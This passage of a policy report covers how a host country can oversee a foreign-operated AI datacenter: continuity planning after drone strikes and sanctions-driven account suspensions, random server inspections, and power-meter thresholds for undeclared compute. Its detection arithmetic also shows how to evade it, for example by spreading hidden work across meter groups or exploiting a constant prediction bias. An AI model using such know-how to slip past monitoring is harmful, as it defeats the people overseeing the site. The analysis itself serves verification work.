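Cloud companies expect datacenters to fail occasionally, so they divide each region into zones with separate buildings and power supplies. If accidents shut each zone on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, any two zones would fail together on only one day in a million. That calculation doesn't apply when an enemy attacks several zones at once. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region. According to the article, the Uptime Institute, a datacenter research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

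The local customers who lost service had no say in the conflict between Iran and the United States. A host takes on some of this risk when it accepts a site that a foreign power's enemies may want to attack. Brookings warns that thicker walls, underground halls and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long attack by cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the site. An agreement with the operator can't guarantee the building's safety either.

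The host can still reduce the harm to its own people. It can ask for new datacenters to be built some distance from homes and hospitals, and specify in the permit who pays for extra protection. Fire crews and electricity engineers can practise at the site before an emergency. The host should also keep copies of its essential data somewhere the same attack is unlikely to reach. A second site belonging to the same American company might be a poor choice, because an enemy could attack both for the same reason.

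Some countries will have to store a copy of their data abroad, which may conflict with their rules on keeping it in the country. Estonia accepted storage abroad after cyberattacks in 2007 exposed how much it depended on digital services. Its copies in Luxembourg include the population, land and business registers.

### Two disputed suspensions by Microsoft

A customer can also lose service while the datacenter is working normally. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

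Microsoft says it was in contact with the court from February, throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* notes that this did not settle who had disconnected Khan. A Microsoft legal director later told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, but Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company then asked to change that testimony. Everyone seems to agree that Khan lost his account after the sanctions and that the court as a whole kept its service.

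The other case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian company that has about 8% of India's refining capacity and whose Russian owners include the oil company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company later that month. Nayara told an Indian court that employees could not reach their email or the company data they needed for daily work (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025). According to S&P Global, Nayara blamed the suspension on "Microsoft's unilateral interpretation of recent EU sanctions".

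Nayara turned to the Indian internet company Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Microsoft restored its services on 30 July, shortly before the court hearing, and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. The court closed the case but told Nayara it could return if the problem recurred (Rediff (2025)). The lawsuit may have persuaded Microsoft to restore the services, but the talks with the EU could also explain the decision.

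Neither India nor the United States had imposed the sanctions that led to Nayara's suspension. A host therefore has to consider the laws of any government that can pressure the operator, as well as orders and export controls from the operator's home government. The case is also a good reason for an operator to have a local subsidiary with staff and property, because a local court can then act against it quickly.

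Each case concerns office software and a single customer, so they are weak evidence about how likely an operator is to cut off an entire country. They suggest a host should prepare for the loss of one ministry's or one official's accounts as well as a general shutdown. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any suspension, unless the law forbids giving notice, and let the customer download its data during that time. The contract could also limit a suspension to the person or organisation under sanctions.

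### Keeping essential services running

The available continuity measures work against different kinds of loss, so a host will probably need several of them.

| Measure | If the site is destroyed | If the operator suspends one customer | If the site loses its foreign control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback machines elsewhere in the country | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Code held by a third party | Helps only with other machines | Helps only with other machines | Helps if local staff can install it |
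| Domestic staff who can run the site | Little help | Little help | Helps |
| Open-weight models | Help only with other machines | Help only with other machines | Help if the site's own models stop working |

Fallback machines are the most useful measure and usually the most expensive. The host can limit the cost by deciding in advance which services must continue. If its public services normally use 2,000 chips and the essential ones need a fifth of that, the host would need 400 chips. At $30,000 each, these would cost $12 million, plus the servers and the building. Scientists could use the chips in normal times and pause their work in an emergency. The fallback should not depend on the main site's control plane or login system, since the fallback and the main site might then fail together.

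In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use it if a court forced the company to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to fight any such order. This would protect customers better than a promise of continued service alone, because the partners would not have to persuade Microsoft to hand over the code during the crisis. But the British examiners in Banbury received Huawei's code for years before they could rebuild even one product from it, so a host should ask the third party to rebuild the stored code regularly and run it on a test machine.

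Machines with secure boot also will not run the rebuilt code unless it is signed, so the third party needs the operator's signing keys or a way to install its own. Usually only the chipmaker can sign a chip's own firmware, so the host would have to keep using the last version it received. The stored cloud code also does not include the model weights unless the model's owner has agreed to deposit them.

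The host also needs people who know how to run all this. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five or six people, so a site with five essential posts needs about 25 to 30. The operator's local employees are the obvious choice because they already know the machines, but the operator could order them to stop work or close their accounts from abroad. The host could keep sealed credentials for emergency administrator accounts on site, under two officials' control, and arrange for a domestic company to employ the staff if the operator leaves.

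The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so the host can keep a copy and run it without the developer's permission. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 1,000 of the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on eight Nvidia H200 chips, leaving little room for users' requests. A sensible minimum might therefore be 16 chips, which would cost about $480,000. Serving a whole country's hospitals would take many more chips.

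The reserve model will probably be less capable than the one it replaces, and software written for one model may work badly with another. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which could worry a host that has excluded Huawei. If the host runs the model on its own machines, the developer cannot read requests or cut the service. The model could still have hidden behaviour, so each new reserve copy needs the same tests as the operator's models.

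Rehearsals show whether these measures work together. A host could begin with a test system at a quiet hour, then move one real service to the fallback machines for a day, and later do the same without warning. Each time, it should record how long the service was down and how much data was lost. The operator's engineers should not take part, because in a real dispute they might not be allowed to help.

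A one-day rehearsal can miss slower failures. Some software stops working when it can't renew a licence or security certificate, and that failure might not appear for 90 days. Engineers can look for such failures by moving the clock forward on an isolated copy of the system. Doctors and other users should take part in some rehearsals too, since they would have to decide which work to postpone when only a fifth of the usual computing power is available.

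## A worked oversight plan for one datacenter

Suppose a middle power agrees to host a 300-megawatt AI datacenter run by an American company. The site will serve models to paying customers, train some models for its owner and do confidential work for two of the host government's ministries.

### The site and its cost

The site holds 150,000 AI chips that need about 2 kilowatts each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's datacenter in Abilene was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, or slightly more than 2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's overhead figures give a similar result. A chip of this kind draws about 1.2 kilowatts, the rest of the server adds 53%, and switches and other computing equipment add 14% to that total, which makes 2.1 kilowatts.

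These figures exclude cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds another 20% at peak for the largest cloud companies and 40% for most others, so the grid connection would have to supply 360 to 420 megawatts. If 300 megawatts were the limit for the whole site, it would hold about 107,000 to 125,000 chips. The permit should state whether its limit includes cooling.

At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, the site would cost $11.4 billion, with $7.8 billion going to servers and networks and $3.6 billion to land, buildings and utilities. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the broker Bernstein's estimate of $5.9 million per rack, including the building. At that price, the site's 2,083 racks would cost $12.3 billion.

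Newer chips would change these figures. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost $47 billion per gigawatt, or about $14 billion for 300 megawatts. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives Foxconn's figure of 3,557 racks per gigawatt, so this site would hold only about 77,000 of the newer chips. The host would have to recalculate its inspection plan when the operator replaced the current chips.

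| Assumption | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 150,000, with four in each of 37,500 servers | Invented |
| Power for a busy chip | 2 kilowatts, without cooling | Phillips-Robins and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Power for an idle chip | 0.5 kilowatts | Invented |
| Share of chips busy at any time | 70% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Cost of building the site | $12 billion | Rounded from the Epoch AI and Bernstein estimates |
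| Time from permit to first operation | 30 months | Invented, but within the range for real countries |
| Time from first operation to full capacity | 12 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Oversight staff | 40 people | The size of the UK centre in Banbury |
| Cost per person | $250,000 a year | Invented |
| Typical error in predicting a day's power use | 2% | Invented |

### Staff and yearly cost

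The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) gives the British centre's headcount but not its budget, so the cost per person is a guess. It includes premises and ordinary equipment. The host could divide the 40 people like this:

| Work | Staff |
|---|---|
| Reviewing and rebuilding software | 14 |
| Inspecting servers, buildings and cameras | 8 |
| Reading logs and checking accounts | 6 |
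| Mock attacks and tests of models | 5 |
| Measuring power, cooling and network traffic | 4 |
| Management, contracts and incident reports | 3 |

They would cost $10 million a year. Another $5 million, also an assumption, would pay for outside laboratories, meters and the computers that examiners use to rebuild code. The $15 million total is about 0.13% of the cost of building the site. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running an AI datacenter costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or about $2.6 billion for this one. Oversight would add roughly 0.6% to that.

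Delay would cost the operator far more. If the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a 100-megawatt site scales up, opening a year late would cost about $1.65 billion, or $32 million a week. Each week of delay would then cost more than two years of oversight fees.

### How many servers to inspect

Suppose someone has altered a share *p* of the servers, and inspectors open *n* servers chosen at random. The chance that any one of these is unaltered is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one altered server is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

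| Share of servers altered | Number altered | Chance of finding one in 300 inspections | Chance of finding one in 3,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 375 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | About 38 | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | About 4 | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site. Inspectors would need about 300 checks to find a 1% alteration even at a site ten times as large. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes that nuclear inspectors examine a similar number of items, about 250 in an average inventory.

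The host in this example chooses 3,000 inspections a year. If each takes two people an hour, that is 6,000 hours of work, or about four full-time jobs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a GB200 chip initially earns about $10 an hour. At that rate, the operator would lose about $120,000 a year if only the opened server had to stop, and $2.2 million if all 72 chips in its rack did.

The operator must not know in advance which servers the inspectors will choose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that American officials looking for smuggled chips should pick serial numbers at random, ask for those chips at short notice and lend the owner replacements from a reserve stock. The host's inspectors could adapt this procedure by drawing serial numbers at random each morning and going straight to the racks.

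They should spread the work over the year, with 750 inspections each quarter. If 0.1% of the servers stay altered all year, inspectors still have a 95% chance of finding at least one during the year, and a 53% chance of doing so in the first quarter. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar arithmetic to chips that store traces of a forbidden training run. An operator who used fewer chips for longer would gain very little, because inspectors would sample each chip more often.

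All these percentages assume that an inspector who opens an altered server recognises the alteration. If inspectors recognise only one in ten alterations, 300 inspections at a site with 1% of its servers altered have a 26% chance of finding one, the same as if 0.1% were altered and inspectors recognised every alteration. If the alteration is inside the chip and looks normal, 3,000 inspections are no more likely to find it than one.

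Sampling also doesn't help inspectors find a flaw in software that every server runs. The first server they open will contain it, and if they don't recognise it there, they won't recognise it in the other 2,999. The host needs a long, careful review of one copy, which is why 14 of the 40 staff work on software. Sampling can then confirm that the other servers run the reviewed version.

Even if 3,000 inspections find nothing, up to about 38 servers, with 150 chips in total, could still be altered. That is too few chips to train a frontier model but could be enough to copy a ministry's documents.

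### What a power meter would notice

The host's meter measures only the power supplied to the computing equipment. On an average day, 105,000 busy chips and 45,000 idle ones draw about 233 megawatts. The host's prediction from the declared jobs is typically off by 2%, or 4.7 megawatts, even when the operator is honest. The host sets its alarm at 14 megawatts above the prediction, three times that error. If daily errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an honest operator would set off the alarm about once every two years.

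Putting an idle chip to work adds 1.5 kilowatts, so reaching the alarm level would take about 9,300 hidden chips, or 6% of the site's total.

| Undeclared work | Extra power | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 chips for a day | 22.5 megawatts | 97% |
| 9,300 chips for a day | 14 megawatts | About half |
| 3,000 chips for a day | 4.5 megawatts | 2% |
| 3,000 chips for 30 days, using the monthly average | 4.5 megawatts | 99% |
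| 100 chips for a year | 0.15 megawatts | Practically none |

The monthly average is so much better because random errors partly cancel out over 30 days, but a constant error does not. If the host always overestimated the power for declared jobs by 1%, the operator could hide about 1,600 busy chips in the difference indefinitely. An operator who knew how the host made its predictions could try to create such an error.

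Sudden jumps in power are poor evidence of hidden work. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), an AI training site's demand can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts in a second when a large job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. A 14-megawatt jump would not stand out from these changes, so the host should use daily energy totals.

A separate meter for every 20 racks would help, because the same 2% error would put the alarm level at about 90 hidden chips in one group. But the operator could avoid these alarms by spreading the work across all 104 groups, since 89 chips in each again adds up to about 9,300. The meters would also raise about one false alarm a week across the site, and probably more, because a small group's power use varies more than the whole site's.

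The host could also look for the regular rhythm of a training run. Kimpson and colleagues reported high detection rates in simulations, but in their model of a whole datacenter, the main job uses 90% of peak power for computing, and small training runs that together use 5% are treated as normal background. At this site, 5% would be 7,500 chips, so the method might catch an operator who used the whole site for training but miss a hidden run on a small part of it.

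### A timetable for the host

The host should start hiring when it grants the permit, or sooner, because security clearance is slow. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that one recruit had waited more than a year for clearance during the pandemic.

| Stage | Work for the host | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the permit, about 12 months | Write the five claims into the agreement; settle access with the chipmaker; arrange fallback machines | The parent company has signed and paid its deposit |
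| Construction, months 1–30 | Look for undeclared rooms and cables; install meters; rebuild the control software; count chips as they arrive | The rebuilt software matches the operator's |
| Opening, month 30 | Inspect 300 servers; test the ministries' keys; stage a mock attack; disconnect the foreign control plane for a day | The ministries send no confidential data until these tests succeed |
| Growth, months 30–42 | Inspect each new batch of servers and measure its normal power use | The host has counted every chip |
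| Every year | 3,000 server inspections; 12 unannounced visits; a new mock attack; a 30-day drill without the foreign control plane | The host publishes its verdict by a fixed date |

The opening will probably be the most difficult stage, because chips usually arrive near the end of construction. The host can reduce the pressure to finish testing quickly by letting the operator serve its own customers once the software matches and the logs and meters work. The ministries would wait for the remaining tests, so a problem with their encryption keys would not cost the operator $32 million a week.

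During construction, the host should compare the cooling units and backup generators on site with the approved plans. If the operator installs enough cooling for 450 megawatts of chips, it may be planning a larger site than it declared. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, so an estimate for this site could easily fall between about 210 and 420 megawatts.

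### How far to trust each claim

The confidence levels in this table are judgments, apart from the percentages, which come from the calculations for this site.

| Claim | Main checks | Confidence after the first full year | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator does not read the ministries' data | Keys held by the host; confidential computing; live administrator logs | High for stored data, moderate for data in use | The chipmaker's keys; physical attacks on chips; routes that the logs miss |
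| The operator cannot cut or degrade service without notice | Daily test questions; a 30-day drill | High that local staff can run the site for 30 days, low that nobody will order a shutdown | Decisions made abroad; the supply of parts and updates |
| The machines run only declared work | Job records; power meters; re-running samples of work | 97% for 15,000 hidden chips in a day, very low for 100 | Small jobs; the purpose of declared jobs |
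| The hardware and software are what the operator says they are | 3,000 inspections; code review; attestation | 95% if 0.1% of servers have a change that inspectors would recognise | Functions hidden in the chip's design; flaws that reviewers missed |
| Outsiders cannot steal from or sabotage the site | Mock attacks; cameras; checks on accounts and security fixes | Moderate against criminals, low against a major intelligence service | Intruders already inside; a military attack |

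The host should not average these results into one score. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule-breaker will choose the route least likely to be detected, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. At this site, a company under orders to spy would have no reason to alter 375 servers when 100 ordinary ones could do the work without setting off an alarm.

The host can also use the weakest check to decide which work to keep elsewhere. The ministries could use the site for tax forms and routine medical records, but keep intelligence files and military plans on a national system.

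### Warning, restriction and closure

The permit should list the host's responses in advance so that the operator can't negotiate a new one after every finding. A warning gives the operator 14 days to correct the problem and starts the daily penalties. A restriction stops the operator from adding chips or customers, and the ministries move their confidential work to the fallback machines. Closure ends the operator's role and shuts down the machines once essential services have moved.

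| Finding | Response | When the host goes further |
|---|---|---|
| A late report, or a published flaw that the operator hasn't fixed within 14 days | Warning | Restriction after three in a year |
| A power alarm that the operator cannot explain within 72 hours | Warning, with the affected racks switched off | Restriction if inspectors find undeclared work |
| Administrator logs missing for more than an hour | Warning | Restriction after 24 hours |
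| Software that doesn't match the reviewed code | Warning, and a return to the last approved version | Restriction if the operator can't explain the difference within seven days |
| A server with an alteration that a laboratory confirms | Restriction and another 3,000 inspections | Closure if the operator made the change deliberately |
| Inspectors refused entry | Restriction on the same day | Closure after seven days |
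| A drill in which the site fails without its foreign control plane | Restriction for essential services only | Loss of the right to expand after a second failure |
| A hidden function in software that every server runs | Restriction | Closure if the operator cannot remove it within 30 days |
| Proof that the company deliberately copied ministry data or hid military work | Closure | No further step |

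One altered server leads to a restriction because it is unlikely to be the only one. If inspectors find one in a sample of 3,000, the best estimate is that about 12 of all 37,500 servers are altered. A serial number that doesn't match the inventory is much weaker evidence of tampering, because technicians replace failed chips every day and some will make mistakes in the records.

A power alarm alone should never lead to closure, since the meters will produce dozens of false alarms a year. The host should require at least two independent kinds of evidence, such as a power reading and an administrator's log, before ministers decide to close the site. The operator should have a chance to reply, but the restriction should stay in place while it does.

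The host's duty officer should be able to disconnect the site from foreign networks for up to 24 hours when an emergency can't wait for ministers, for example if the logs show someone copying ministry files out of the site at three in the morning. The yearly drill makes this much safer, because the host will already know whether its hospitals can keep using the site while the connection is down.
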